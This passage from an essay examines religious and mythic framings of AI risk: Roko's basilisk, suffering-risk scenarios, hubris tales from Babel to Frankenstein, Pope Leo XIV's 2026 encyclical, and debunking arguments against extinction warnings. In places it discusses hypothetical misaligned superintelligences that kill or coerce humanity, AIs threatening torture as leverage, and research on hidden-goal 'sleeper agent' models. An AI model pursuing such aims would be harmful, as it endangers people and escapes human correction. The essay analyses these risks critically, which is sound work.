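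The nearest thing to a measurement of anxiety about the basilisk is a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. Of the 1,606 people who answered the question, 142 (8.8 per cent) said they had felt some anxiety. Another 189 (11.8 per cent) said they had, but only because they worried about everything. The other 1,275 said they had felt none. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for the whole community. The question also covered any anxiety at any time, so the results show little about how many people suffered badly.

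The ban made the distress worse. According to RationalWiki, most of the deleted comments argued against Roko, so frightened readers lost access to replies that might have calmed them. The ban also made it harder for outsiders to tell what members believed, because members who thought the idea was silly couldn't say so on the site, and outsiders had only the deletion to judge by.

In 2025, the New York Times described Ziz LaSota, a blogger at the centre of a small group known as the Zizians, as preoccupied with the basilisk. Investigators have linked people in the group to several killings. The newspaper quoted LaSota's blog, where she wrote that she had come to expect all the unfriendly AIs to band together and torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

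LaSota's fear is almost the opposite of Roko's basilisk. Roko's AI is friendly and tortures people who do too little to save the world, whereas LaSota feared that hostile AIs would torture her for trying to save it. The AIs she feared are like the second AI in the worked example, which punishes helpers, so her fear illustrates the many gods objection. Someone who believed in both threats would have no safe course, which ought to make them doubt the reasoning that led to them. LaSota's words don't show what led to the killings, and fear of torture by an AI could at most be part of the explanation. Anna Salamon, who directs a rationalist training organisation, blamed a broader habit of thinking that AI will either bring utopia or "literally kill everybody", which she said was already part of the way to a doomsday cult.

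### Vast suffering that punishes nobody

Most of the futures that worry researchers involve no punishment, though people sometimes describe any future full of suffering as a hell. Researchers use the term "s-risks" for risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything so far.

An AI might run billions of simulated minds to test its plans, and some of them might suffer without the AI noticing or caring. In the race ending of AI 2027, the AIs keep brain scans for study, which could lead to something like this. Like laboratory mice, the victims wouldn't be accused of doing anything wrong, and they couldn't escape by behaving better.

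Threats between AIs could also cause great suffering. If one AI cared about people and a rival did not, the rival might threaten to torture people to get its way. Yudkowsky calls agents that make this kind of threat "utility function inverters" and thinks every sane agent should oppose them, because nobody would want to live in a world where such threats were normal. This is the closest of these dangers to the basilisk, because the suffering serves as a threat. But unlike Roko's donors, who could have paid to avoid punishment, the victims would be hostages used to put pressure on another AI.

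Hell also requires its inhabitants to go on existing, so it has little in common with the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, which would leave nobody alive. Some people who give most weight to preventing suffering are uneasy about campaigns against extinction because, if humanity survived and spread through space, it could create far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth. They therefore judge survival by how much of the future they expect to be happy. Some of them still favour working closely with people who are trying to prevent extinction, since both groups want to keep the worst kinds of AI from being built.

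## Pride and its punishment in stories about AI

Roko's AI would torture donors for doing too little to build it. People who connect AI with punishment more often fault developers for attempting too much. They call this hubris, a word that reminds readers of stories in which proud builders come to ruin.

### Two meanings of hubris

In the second book of the *Rhetoric*, in his discussion of anger, Aristotle defines hubris as doing or saying things that shame someone, only for the pleasure of it. Paying back an injury does not count, because that is revenge. He thinks people enjoy hubris because ill-treating others makes them feel superior, and that the young and the rich are especially prone to it. Athenians could prosecute one another for hubris. The orator Demosthenes wrote a speech against a rich enemy, Meidias, who had punched him in the face at a public festival.

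By this definition, training a powerful AI system isn't hubris, however dangerous it is, because developers aren't doing it to humiliate anyone. The Microsoft chief executive came closer when he boasted that he had made Google dance, since he was enjoying a rival's discomfort, but his company presumably released its product to make money.

In modern use, hubris is overreaching pride that leads to a person's downfall, and it doesn't require a victim. Aristotle's hubris does require a victim, but the offender may go unpunished. Some older Greek texts are nearer to the modern sense. In Aeschylus's play *Persians*, the ghost of King Darius blames his son Xerxes for the defeat of the Persian invasion of Greece, and says that hubris flowers and bears a crop of ruin. Classicists disagree about how much weight to give such passages. Nick Fisher thinks that hubris was essentially an assault on someone's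 honour, while Douglas Cairns argues that it also covered thinking too much of oneself.

The modern word "hubris" implies a downfall, so calling AI development hubris is a prediction that it will end badly and poor evidence for that prediction.

### Punishment and consequence

Darius also says that Zeus punishes excessive pride, so he gives two kinds of explanation for his son's defeat. In one, ruin grows from pride as a crop grows from its seed, without anyone deciding that it should. In the other, Zeus decides to punish. One way to tell which kind of explanation a story gives is to ask whether the harm would still happen without the punisher.

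In the Babel story in Genesis 11, the builders are making good progress on a city and a tower until God comes down, confuses their language and scatters them. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which Peters recalled in his warning, the harm happens without a punisher. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water while his master is out, then forgets the word that stops it. When he splits it with an axe, the two brooms fetch twice as much. The house would flood just as quickly if he were modest and only wanted to help. His master comes home, stops the brooms and doesn't punish him. Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) adds a small punishment when the sorcerer swats Mickey Mouse with the broom.

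Jewish legends about the golem, a clay figure that its maker brings to life with holy letters, differ on whether the maker is punished. In the Talmud, a rabbi called Rava makes a man and sends him to a colleague, who finds that the man can't speak and returns him to dust. Nobody in this story has done anything wrong. In a version that Jakob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows taller every day. To stop it, its maker has to rub a letter off its forehead, which turns the Hebrew word for "truth" into the word for "dead". Once he can no longer reach, he tells it to take off his boots. When it bends down he rubs out the letter, and the clay falls and crushes him.

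A thirteenth-century version is more concerned with pride. The prophet Jeremiah and his companion make a golem, which itself scrapes off the letter and warns them that if they can create a man, people will honour them instead of God. They unmake it without anyone coming to harm, and Jeremiah humbly concludes that people should study this art but not practise it.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and runs away in disgust. The creature seeks company and finds only hatred. Victor agrees to make it a mate, and when he destroys the unfinished mate, the creature kills his closest friend and then his bride. It is punishing him for deserting it and breaking his promise, rather than for his pride in creating it. The novel suggests that nobody need have died if he had looked after it. An 1823 stage version shifted the emphasis to pride with its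 title, *Presumption*, and in an 1831 introduction Shelley wrote of the horror of mocking the Creator's work. Victor is unsure of the moral himself, because as he dies he advises his listener to avoid ambition and then adds that "another may succeed" where he failed.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, used several of these tales when writing about machines that learn in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). He also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener thought magic in such tales is dangerous because it grants wishes literally, and that a machine will likewise pursue the goal people give it, not the one they should have given it. His argument is an early description of misalignment and doesn't involve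 punishment.

Wiener criticised "gadget worshippers", but not mainly for pride. He thought that some of them wanted a machine to make dangerous decisions so that they would not be responsible. A general who lets a computer decide when to fire missiles may trust his own judgment too little.

| Story | Fault | Cause of the harm | Would it happen without a punisher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babel, as usually told | Pride | God | No |
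| The sorcerer's apprentice | Using a spell he half knows | The brooms | Yes |
| Grimm's golem | Letting it grow too tall | Falling clay | Yes |
| *Frankenstein* | Deserting the creature | The creature's revenge | No |
| Wiener's machines | Giving careless orders, shirking responsibility | A machine that obeys literally | Yes |
| The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares | Building what nobody understands | An AI pursuing its own aims | Yes |

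The last row holds even though a superintelligence could kill people as deliberately as Frankenstein's creature does. The creature kills because Victor wronged it, while the AI in the 2025 book would kill people whatever its makers were like. Developers who fear a vengeful AI are closer to Shelley, and those who fear an indifferent one are closer to Goethe.

### What *Magnifica Humanitas* asks for

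The most prominent religious use of a pride story about AI is in *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), the first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, of Pope Leo XIV. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour, and published it ten days later. It is more than 42,000 words long and covers AI in work, education, the media and war.

Leo begins with humanity's choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and people live together. His model for the city is the Jerusalem of Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court who returned in the fifth century BCE to rebuild its walls. The tenth paragraph of the letter, quoted in *Build the Wall!* (Shadle, 2026), defines a "Babel syndrome" whose three symptoms are "the idolatry of profit that sacrifices the weak", a uniformity that cancels out differences, and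 the pretence that one language, even a digital one, can turn everything about a person into "data and performance".

Only the first and third of these resemble pride, and neither is the wish to climb to heaven. Millennial's *Communion, Not Homogeneity* (2026) goes further, arguing that Babel and Jerusalem differ politically and warning against reading them as a simple contrast between pride and humility. The builders of Babel are united because they are all the same, with "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", whereas in Jerusalem each household repairs its own section of the wall. On this reading, the danger in AI is that a few companies will decide how everyone else thinks and works, which could happen even if the companies were modest and their products never failed.

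OSV News' *'Magnifica Humanitas'* reports two passages in which Leo asks for a slowdown. In one, he says that calling for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI" is a way of caring for the human family and does not mean opposing progress. Slower adoption in offices, schools and hospitals would still leave laboratories free to train more powerful systems. In the other, more demanding passage, he says a "more moral AI" is not enough if only a few people decide what is moral, and he asks for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", so that communities can still take part and ask questions. This request resembles the complaint that developers impose risks on people without their consent. It is much vaguer than the halts that Yudkowsky or the 2023 letter called for, since Leo doesn't specify a kind of system, a threshold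 or a length of time.

When he presented the letter, Leo also said that AI "needs to be disarmed", and explained that he had chosen a strong word to awaken consciences. But the letter tells readers not to demonize or idolize their tools. It also treats truth as a common good that does not belong to the powerful.

The encyclical also contains an examination of conscience for the Church, an exercise Catholics use to look for their own sins before confession. It belongs to the first part of repentance, acknowledging a wrong. This sets the letter apart from the secular calls to halt AI development, whose signatories do not confess any wrongdoing. It also fits the story Leo chose, in which Nehemiah fasts and confesses the sins of Israel, including his own and his family's, before asking the Persian king for permission to rebuild Jerusalem.

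Leo presents the harms he warns about as results of human choices, not as punishment. His account of Babel in the seventh paragraph doesn't say that God punished the builders for hubris. Without bold decisions, he writes, many people will be left poor and stranded among the machines that replaced them. Workers can lose their skills when companies watch them and give them repetitive tasks. People who value efficiency above everything come to see themselves as projects to optimize.

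According to Polonetsky and Tene (2026), in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, the writer Yuval Levin responded to the encyclical by turning to Psalm 115 for a biblical account of this kind of harm. The psalm mocks idols that have mouths but can't speak, and says that those who make them become like them. Nobody has to punish such an idol-maker, because his loss comes from what he worships. Polonetsky and Tene draw the lesson that people who build an intelligence without compassion may teach themselves to do without it too. This warning about character would apply to a perfectly safe machine as well as to a lethal one.

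### Does God punish pride at Babel?

Commentators often add the punishment that Leo leaves out. In Haldar's version of the Babel story, in *The Pope and the AI profiteers*, God punishes the builders for their hubris by breaking humanity into different languages and cultures. WNYC's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* also says that the story ends with God punishing humans for hubris. Yet Haldar compares AI companies with the banks before 2008, when insiders insisted that they had mastered a system outsiders could not understand. That comparison is about consequences rather than punishment, since nobody caused the financial crisis to punish the bankers, and many of the people who lost their homes had never worked in a bank.

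The Hebrew story of Babel is nine verses long and never mentions pride. The builders say that they want a city, a tower with its top in the heavens, and a name for themselves, so that they won't be scattered. God observes that they are one people with one language, that this is only the beginning, and that nothing they plan will be beyond them. He confuses their speech and scatters them without killing anyone, and they stop building the city.

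Theodore Hiebert, a biblical scholar, argued in 2007 that the Tower of Babel story explains where the world's cultures come from and isn't about pride or punishment. *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?* (Dart, 2007) reported this new view for a general audience. On this reading, the builders' aim is the one they state, to stay together in one place, and God wants humanity to spread out and differ. Other passages give some support. Deuteronomy uses a similar phrase for Canaanite cities with walls up to heaven, where it means only that the walls are very high. In the next chapter of Genesis, God promises Abraham a great name, so wanting one can't be wicked in itself.

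The older reading still has defenders. *The Deceptive Simplicity of Babel* (Middleton, 2022) says that Hiebert challenged almost every previous interpretation and that André LaCocque criticized him for it. The older reading also fits the story's place in Genesis, after the stories of Adam and Eve, Cain and the flood, in each of which God responds to a wrong. It fits the contrast with Abraham too, who receives his name from God, whereas the builders try to make their own.

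If Hiebert is right, Leo's reading of Babel is closer to Genesis than the newspaper summaries of it are, because Leo also complains of uniformity. But on Hiebert's reading the scattering is a gift, which makes the story harder to use as a threat.

Church Life Journal's *The Mystery of Language and the Mystery of Pentecost* describes critics in late antiquity who asked why God would punish the builders of Babel by taking away their common language, which helps people to live in peace, when the loss would not stop them from sinning. Their question matters for AI because the builders worked together, while AI companies and governments compete, and each says that it can't slow down because the others won't. A treaty to halt them would need something like the agreement that God broke up at Babel.

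The rabbis found other faults in the builders of Babel. Polonetsky and Tene quote a tradition from *Pirkei d'Rabbi Eliezer*, an early medieval collection, in which the tower had grown so high that it took a year to carry a brick to the top. The builders kept working when a worker fell and died, but sat down and wept when a brick fell. Polonetsky and Tene apply this to firms that treat their staff as costs to remove and replace them with AI. The fault here is contempt for the workers. Aristotle would have recognised it as a slight but not as hubris, because the builders take no pleasure in it.

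Chopra-McGowan (2026), in *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I*, published in the Jesuit magazine America, argues that the encyclical contrasts the two stories too neatly, making Babel a warning against technological arrogance and Nehemiah a model of ethical rebuilding when the biblical texts are more complicated. She accepts that an encyclical, like a sermon and unlike a scholarly commentary, picks out the themes it needs. But she points out that Nehemiah's walls also shut people out, and Shadle likewise calls the wall an ambivalent image. The Book of Nehemiah supports this reading, since Nehemiah tells his neighbours that they have no share in Jerusalem, and after the wall is finished he curses and beats men who have married foreign women.

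Leo could answer that in the same book Nehemiah forces rich creditors to return the fields and houses they took from the poor, which is what Leo wants from the people who profit from AI. But developers who see themselves as Nehemiah may also feel entitled to build a wall around their technology and decide who comes in. Readers therefore need some standard from outside the two stories, such as the dignity and participation that Leo discusses later.

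Other religious writers have used the Babel story in different ways. Catholic Religious Australia's *Babel, Jerusalem and the challenge of artificial intelligence*, a reflection on the encyclical, reads the story as a critique of pride, centralised power and the illusion that people can do without God. The Remnant's *Leo XIV’s AI Encyclical Turns Synodality Into a New Tower of Babel* turns the charge against the pope, objecting to synodality, his practice of governing the Church through wide consultation. AEI's *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language* argues from ancient Jewish sources that Leo gives only part of the traditional view of the power of language. Because both the pope and his opponents can use the story, it does little to show who is proud, and a critic who compares a particular company to Babel needs evidence about that company.

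### Whether extinction warnings are hubris stories

People who warn of extinction accuse developers of something like arrogance, as Yudkowsky did in TIME and Coxon did when he resigned. The chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" in Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares the companies' plans for controlling a superintelligence with the confident theories of alchemists.

The warning in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies to modest builders as well as proud ones. The book compares building a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back to the workshop for repairs. Space agencies employ careful people who test everything many times, and they still lose probes. According to the book, a superintelligence would be harder to get right than a probe, because its makers understand it less and it may resist correction.

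How far a warning of AI extinction is about pride depends on how much of the risk it attributes to the developers' attitude. Critics can test this by replacing the arrogant developers with humble ones and asking whether the disaster still happens. Counting the warning's insults won't settle it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an arrogant company has a 95 per cent chance of causing extinction and a careful, modest one has an 85 per cent chance. Persuading every developer to be humble would then remove about a tenth of the danger. If the chances were 20 per cent and 2 per cent, it would remove nine-tenths.

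Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the first case. Amodei is closer to the second, because he thinks cautious builders can reduce the risk. His warning is therefore more of a hubris story than theirs, although he is much politer about the industry.

If pride is most of the problem, developers should be humble, which means testing more, listening to critics, admitting what they don't know and building slowly. If the difficulty of the task is most of the problem, they should not build at all, at least until they know far more. In that case, a company that went ahead carefully would still kill everyone. The danger is greatest for developers who are proud of their caution, because every sign of their own modesty would reassure them.

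Humility and abstention often go together in practice, because a humble developer may admit that he doesn't understand the system and leave it alone. Yudkowsky stopped in 2002 for roughly that reason. But a humble engineer might still do harm if he judged, after much consultation, that he had a duty to build AI, and a conceited engineer would be harmless if he gave up AI to make films.

One can also regard the attempt itself as the sin, however careful the builder, as the title *Presumption* suggests for Frankenstein. Yudkowsky and Soares don't, since they hope that humanity will build superintelligence one day. The limit they see comes from present knowledge, so research could move it, unlike a limit set by God.

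### Accelerationists and the charge of timidity

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, reject the accusation of pride and think the real fault is fear. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argues this in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He complains that the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods, haunts people's nightmares in updated forms such as *Frankenstein*, *Oppenheimer* and *The Terminator*. He writes that humans are not primitives who cower before lightning, and that "the lightning works for us". He also lists "existential risk" among the ideas he calls enemies.

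Andreessen also makes a moral accusation, writing that slowing AI will cause deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". The first claim is serious, and Amodei's argument from his father's death is a milder form of it. The second is an exaggeration, because people who delay a technology to prevent deaths do not intend to kill anyone. The whole argument also depends on AI delivering benefits such as saving people from cancer, which it could not do if it killed everyone.

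In an essay of the same year, *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen suggests that the warnings are a kind of boasting. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Von Neumann was talking about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later agonised over it. An AI researcher who says that his work could end the world is also saying that it is extremely important. Yudkowsky saw this temptation in himself when he looked back on his early plans. But a vain researcher can still be right about the danger, just as Oppenheimer's feelings had no effect on what the bomb could do.

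Peter Thiel makes a religious version of the charge. In recordings of his 2025 lectures that the Washington Post obtained, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky as an example of the type. He argued that people who fear catastrophe would accept a world government that promises to protect them from it. In Matthew 25, an older Christian text, timidity leads to punishment. Just before the judgment scene, a master entrusts money to three servants. Two trade with it and double it. The third is afraid and buries his share, and the master has him thrown into the darkness outside.

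The parable of the talents works as a rebuke only because the servant was wrong about the risk, or at least because trading could not have destroyed his master's whole estate and everyone living on it. If it could have, burying the money would have been sensible. Stories in which the bold prosper have the same weakness as stories in which the proud fall, because both let the character of an AI's builder decide the outcome. According to the argument for extinction, the builder's character mostly won't decide it.

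### Immanent justice

Immanent justice is the idea that wrongdoing brings misfortune by itself, even when nothing connects the two. Psychologists have studied this way of thinking, and it may explain why people so readily take a warning about consequences as a warning of punishment. The psychologist Jean Piaget described it in children in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932).

Piaget and his colleagues told Swiss children about two boys who steal apples from an orchard. A policeman catches one of them. The other runs away and falls into a river when the rotten bridge he is crossing breaks. The researchers then asked whether the boy would have fallen if he had crossed the same bridge without stealing anything. This question separates the theft from the flight it caused. The share of children whose answers treated the fall as a punishment was 86 per cent at age six, 73 per cent at seven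 and eight, 54 per cent at nine and ten, and 34 per cent at eleven and twelve.

Piaget thought that children outgrow the idea as they learn to reason about fairness with one another. Later work suggests that many never fully do. Lakshmi Raman and Gerald Winer reported in 2004 that adults gave more answers based on it than children did. In a related experiment in 1966, Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons had 72 female students watch another woman apparently receive painful electric shocks when she made mistakes in a learning task. The students disparaged her more when they believed that her suffering would continue and that they could do nothing about it, and most when she seemed to be suffering for their sake. Lerner explained this by a need to believe that the world is just. In his view, people who see an innocent person suffer and can't help persuade themselves that she isn't so innocent.

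These experiments are about misfortunes that have already happened, while extinction is a prediction. A closer comparison is Jane Risen and Thomas Gilovich's 2008 study of the belief that it is unlucky to tempt fate. Participants read about a student called Jon who had applied to Stanford and whose mother sent him a Stanford T-shirt before he heard the result. Those who read that he wore it the next day thought him less likely to get in than those who read that he put it away in a drawer. The shirt could not have affected the university's decision, but wearing it looked presumptuous.

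AI executives who promise in public to build minds greater than any human's can seem to be tempting fate, which may make a disaster more believable to some listeners. A reader who dislikes the executives may later remember the engineering argument as a story about their pride. The feeling that pride invites disaster could also help explain why journalists added a punishment to the story of Babel that Leo had not mentioned, though centuries of paintings and sermons that told the story that way probably explain it well enough.

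The research doesn't fit every part of the extinction argument. People who believe that everyone gets what they deserve should find it hard to accept that a few companies could kill eight billion others, most of whom have done nothing to provoke it. They may therefore doubt the warning, or look for some guilt that the whole species shares. The same belief might comfort developers who consider themselves decent and careful. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility on AI warnings. A fairly easy experiment would give two groups the same technical argument, describe the developers as arrogant to one group and humble to the other, and ask both how likely the disaster is. If the first group gave higher estimates, the difference would measure the effect of the description, though some of it might be reasonable, since arrogant people do make more mistakes.

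Such an experiment would provide evidence about its participants but not about AI. The children who thought the boy fell in because he had stolen the apples were wrong about the cause, but the bridge was rotten, and an honest boy who crossed it would have fallen in too.

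## Whether the religious resemblance counts against the warnings

Like the rotten bridge in Piaget's story, a superintelligence could be deadly even if many people feared it for bad reasons. Some critics nevertheless think that the resemblance of AI warnings to religious prophecy is a reason to doubt them. Others object that the warnings advertise AI and distract people from the harm it already causes, but the warnings could have those effects even if they were true.

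### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it comes from. The one against AI warnings runs roughly as follows.

1. Warnings of AI extinction share motifs with religious predictions of the end of the world.
2. Religious predictions of the end have always failed.
3. Whatever made those predictions unreliable probably makes the AI warnings unreliable too.
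4. So the AI warnings deserve less belief than they would otherwise.

Critics usually argue for the shared motifs and the record of failure, but they tend to assume the common cause, even though their conclusion depends on it.

Thelot, whose essay matched AI stories with six stages of millenarian belief, relies partly on a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Thelot concludes that these similarities give policymakers reason to worry less about the warnings, which are interesting mainly as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". A writer for Human Progress, a website that documents improvements in living standards, makes a similar argument from failed secular predictions. The writer compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and asks by what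 date Yudkowsky would admit that he was wrong. The writer expects he never will, because "for a doomsday cultist, apocalypse lurks around every corner".

Ryan Briggs made a milder version of the argument in *The AI Messiah*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He groups AI warnings with other claims that a godlike creature is coming, perhaps soon, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare properly and perish if we don't. He says such claims are rarely correct, but adds that he wasn't trying to dissuade anyone from thinking AI is dangerous.

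A student of philosophy and religious studies posted a longer version on the same forum, comparing AI researchers with American evangelicals who expect the end soon and with climate scientists, whose forecasts can also sound apocalyptic. The student trusts the climate scientists because their methods are sound and their forecasts have done well. In one review, 10 of 17 older projections closely matched the warming that followed. But AI researchers have a history of promising too much. In 1973 a report on British AI research described widespread disappointment, and in 1992 Japan closed its Fifth Generation computing project, which had cost about $850 million and missed its main goals. The student was 95 per cent sure of the religious parallel but unsure how much it should lower anyone's belief that AI is dangerous, and still thought the danger was real.

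This comparison weakens the debunking argument, because if climate forecasts can sound apocalyptic and still be trustworthy, an apocalyptic tone doesn't discredit a warning. The student separates good forecasts from bad ones by their methods and results, which a reader can check without considering religious motifs. The disappointments of 1973 and 1992 also concerned the speed of AI progress, which forecasters have since underestimated. In 2021 professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The actual score was about 50 per cent. That doesn't show that a superintelligence would be misaligned, but it makes past hype a poor reason to expect slow progress.

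A columnist for Blaze Media makes a religious version of the argument, calling the fear of AI "The Evil God Delusion". The columnist holds that no evil god exists or can exist, so people can't build one. This would be a good reply to someone who thought AI would be divine, but a machine could kill people with superior ability alone, and Christians already accept that plagues can kill without being gods.

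### Which predictions to count

How bad the record looks depends on which predictions it includes. A reader who replied to Briggs suggested adding some others. In 1942 a physicist says that atomic weapons are coming and could one day end humanity. In January 2020 a doctor says that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down a province. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztecs that strangers have landed from giant boats, and they ignore him because their priests' prophecies have always failed.

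Like AI researchers, the physicist and the doctor were warning about things that people could investigate. The Aztec example is more doubtful, since many historians now think that the story of the Aztecs taking Cortés for a returning god dates from after the conquest. If they are right, the example still shows that people can fit a real catastrophe into a religious plot, so a story with a religious shape may be true.

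*Memetic Judo #1*, a blog post about answering this argument, includes a passage in which Will Petillo counts only warnings that many relevant experts supported. He lists four from memory. He thinks that Malthus's prediction of overpopulation was false, though hardly a doomsday prediction, and that the warnings about the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war were mostly true and led people to act. None of the four dangers would clearly have killed everyone, so the list supports trusting experts about great harm more than about extinction.

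A warning can also look false because people heeded it. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it began to recover. Jonah's prediction that Nineveh would fall failed for the same reason, and anyone who judged him only by the outcome would have to call him a false prophet.

The failed predictions of the people giving the warnings are more relevant than those of strangers. *The Guardian*'s *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", which is good evidence that he can be badly overconfident about dates. But the reviewer adds that "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right", and Yudkowsky's present claim has no date. He says that everyone will die if somebody builds a superintelligence. Nobody has built one,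 so our survival so far does not refute him. This protects him from the question in Human Progress, but it also makes his claim harder to test.

### Survivors and true warnings

No one would survive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction. Every surviving civilisation will therefore have seen only false warnings of its own extinction, however often such warnings come true elsewhere. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

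This reply is good but not as strong as it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all inhabited planets are safe, so that extinction warnings there never come true, and that on the other half each warning has a 10 per cent chance of coming true. After ten warnings, all the safe planets still have inhabitants, but only about 35 per cent of the dangerous ones do. A survivor who knew this should think it about 74 per cent likely that she lived on a safe planet, up from 50 per cent before the warnings. So surviving many warnings can be evidence that the warnings are unreliable.

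Philosophers disagree about whether people may reason as if they were picked at random from a crowd of survivors. Some say that we can't learn anything from our own survival, because we could never have observed anything else. On either view, we can learn little about a machine that has never existed from having survived past dangers. Survivors can also tell when a predicted date was wrong. William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and his followers knew the next morning that his method of reading the book of Daniel had failed.

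### A claim's shape and its mechanism

A warning's religious language can tell us something about the person giving it, but not whether the warning is true. If an engineer wrote to a town in the language of Revelation to say that its gas main was leaking, the residents would still need to test the air. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes this point about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It argues that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether it is right, however tempting it may be for a reviewer to reflect on the book's cultural moment. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the large number of predicted technological apocalypses suggests a common pattern in how such ideas spread, but agrees that each prediction has its own reasoning and should be judged separately.

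Some critics do examine the reasoning. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes through the warnings step by step, from the intelligence explosion to the superintelligence that would follow and its lethal misalignment. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. It points out that nearly every chapter of their book opens with an allegory or is a story, and that the tale of Sable fills one of the book's three parts.

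That is a more serious objection than a likeness to Revelation, because a parable can make a mechanism easy to imagine without showing that it is real. Researchers can test parts of the argument, though, such as whether training removes a hidden aim, as Hubinger and his colleagues did in *Sleeper Agents*. The claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone is much harder to test safely.

Most people can't assess the mechanism for themselves. One reader of *The AI Messiah* says that people learn to give little weight to how convincing an argument sounds after hearing many convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong. People who can't assess the mechanism can reasonably use outside signs, such as the warnings' resemblance to failed prophecies. But that resemblance is a weaker sign than whether well-informed people agree with the warnings, particularly those who lose something by saying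 so.

Another reader thought the danger might be real but that people might be forcing it into a Christian plot, in which a single powerful being arrives at a single moment. If so, the resemblance is more a reason to consider other versions of the danger, such as many AI systems gradually taking over the economy, than to relax.

### Whether the likeness comes from the critic

The debunking argument also depends on AI warnings really having religious motifs, but a critic can find such motifs in anything. Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015) shows this with the practice of not stepping in front of buses, which are dangerous regardless of any resemblance to religion. The practice has a commandment, a sin, a ritual of looking both ways, crossing guards as priests, holy places painted on the road, and terrible vengeance for the wicked.

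The essay then concedes that this reply goes too far. Some movements are more like religions than others, because people build their friendships, worldview and taste in art around them. Environmentalism is more like a religion than gun control is. But the essay suggests that "community" or "culture" usually describes such movements better than "religion", which implies that members rely on blind faith.

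If a critic chooses in advance which features to compare, the calls to halt AI resemble the story of Nineveh mainly in asking people to stop, and the main extinction scenarios have no judge. The warnings therefore share only some of the religious motifs that the critic claims. Even a close match would not settle whether the warnings are right, because a community can form around a true belief as easily as a false one.

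### How much the resemblance should change a belief

The size of the effect depends on how much more often the motifs appear in false warnings than in true ones. In an invented example, someone initially gives an AI extinction warning a 10 per cent chance of being true, as if it were one of 1,000 warnings of which 100 are true.

| How often the motifs appear | True warnings with motifs | False warnings with motifs | Belief after noticing the motifs |
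|---|---|---|---|
| In 80% of true and 80% of false warnings | 80 | 720 | 80 out of 800, or 10% |
| In 50% of true and 90% of false warnings | 50 | 810 | 50 out of 860, or about 6% |

If the motifs are equally common in true and false warnings, their presence gives no reason to change one's belief. If they are rarer in true warnings, the probability that a warning containing them is true falls to about 6 per cent, not to zero. On the same figures, the probability for a warning without them rises to about 36 per cent, since 50 of the 140 such warnings would be true. A critic who finds a warning less credible because it contains the motifs should therefore find one without them, such as the letter "Pacing the Frontier", more credible.

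To lower belief to 1 per cent, the critic would have to think that only about 8 per cent of true warnings contain the motifs. That is hard to believe, because people describing real dangers often borrow religious language. Oppenheimer said that the first atomic test reminded him of a line from the Bhagavad Gita about becoming death, the destroyer of worlds, and scientists who feared nuclear war created the Doomsday Clock. Someone whose 10 per cent already allows for the record of failed prophecies would also be counting the same evidence twice if they lowered it again because the warnings resemble those prophecies.

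Even a fall to 6 per cent does not support Thelot's conclusion about policy. A 6 per cent chance of killing eight billion people still means more than 450 million expected deaths. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, estimates that commercial flying has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights, and offers that rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk from AI. Religious motifs would have to be about a million times more common in false warnings than in true ones to lower a 10 per cent belief to that limit.

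Price helped to found a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risks, so he has some interest in people taking them seriously. His rule could also seem to forbid almost anything, since anyone can describe a big enough disaster. He answers that this problem, known as Pascal's mugging, arises when the probabilities are tiny, whereas many experts put the chance of an AI disaster far higher. The rule covers when to investigate a danger, not whether a government should halt AI development, which would have drawbacks of its own.

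### Whether doom talk serves the industry

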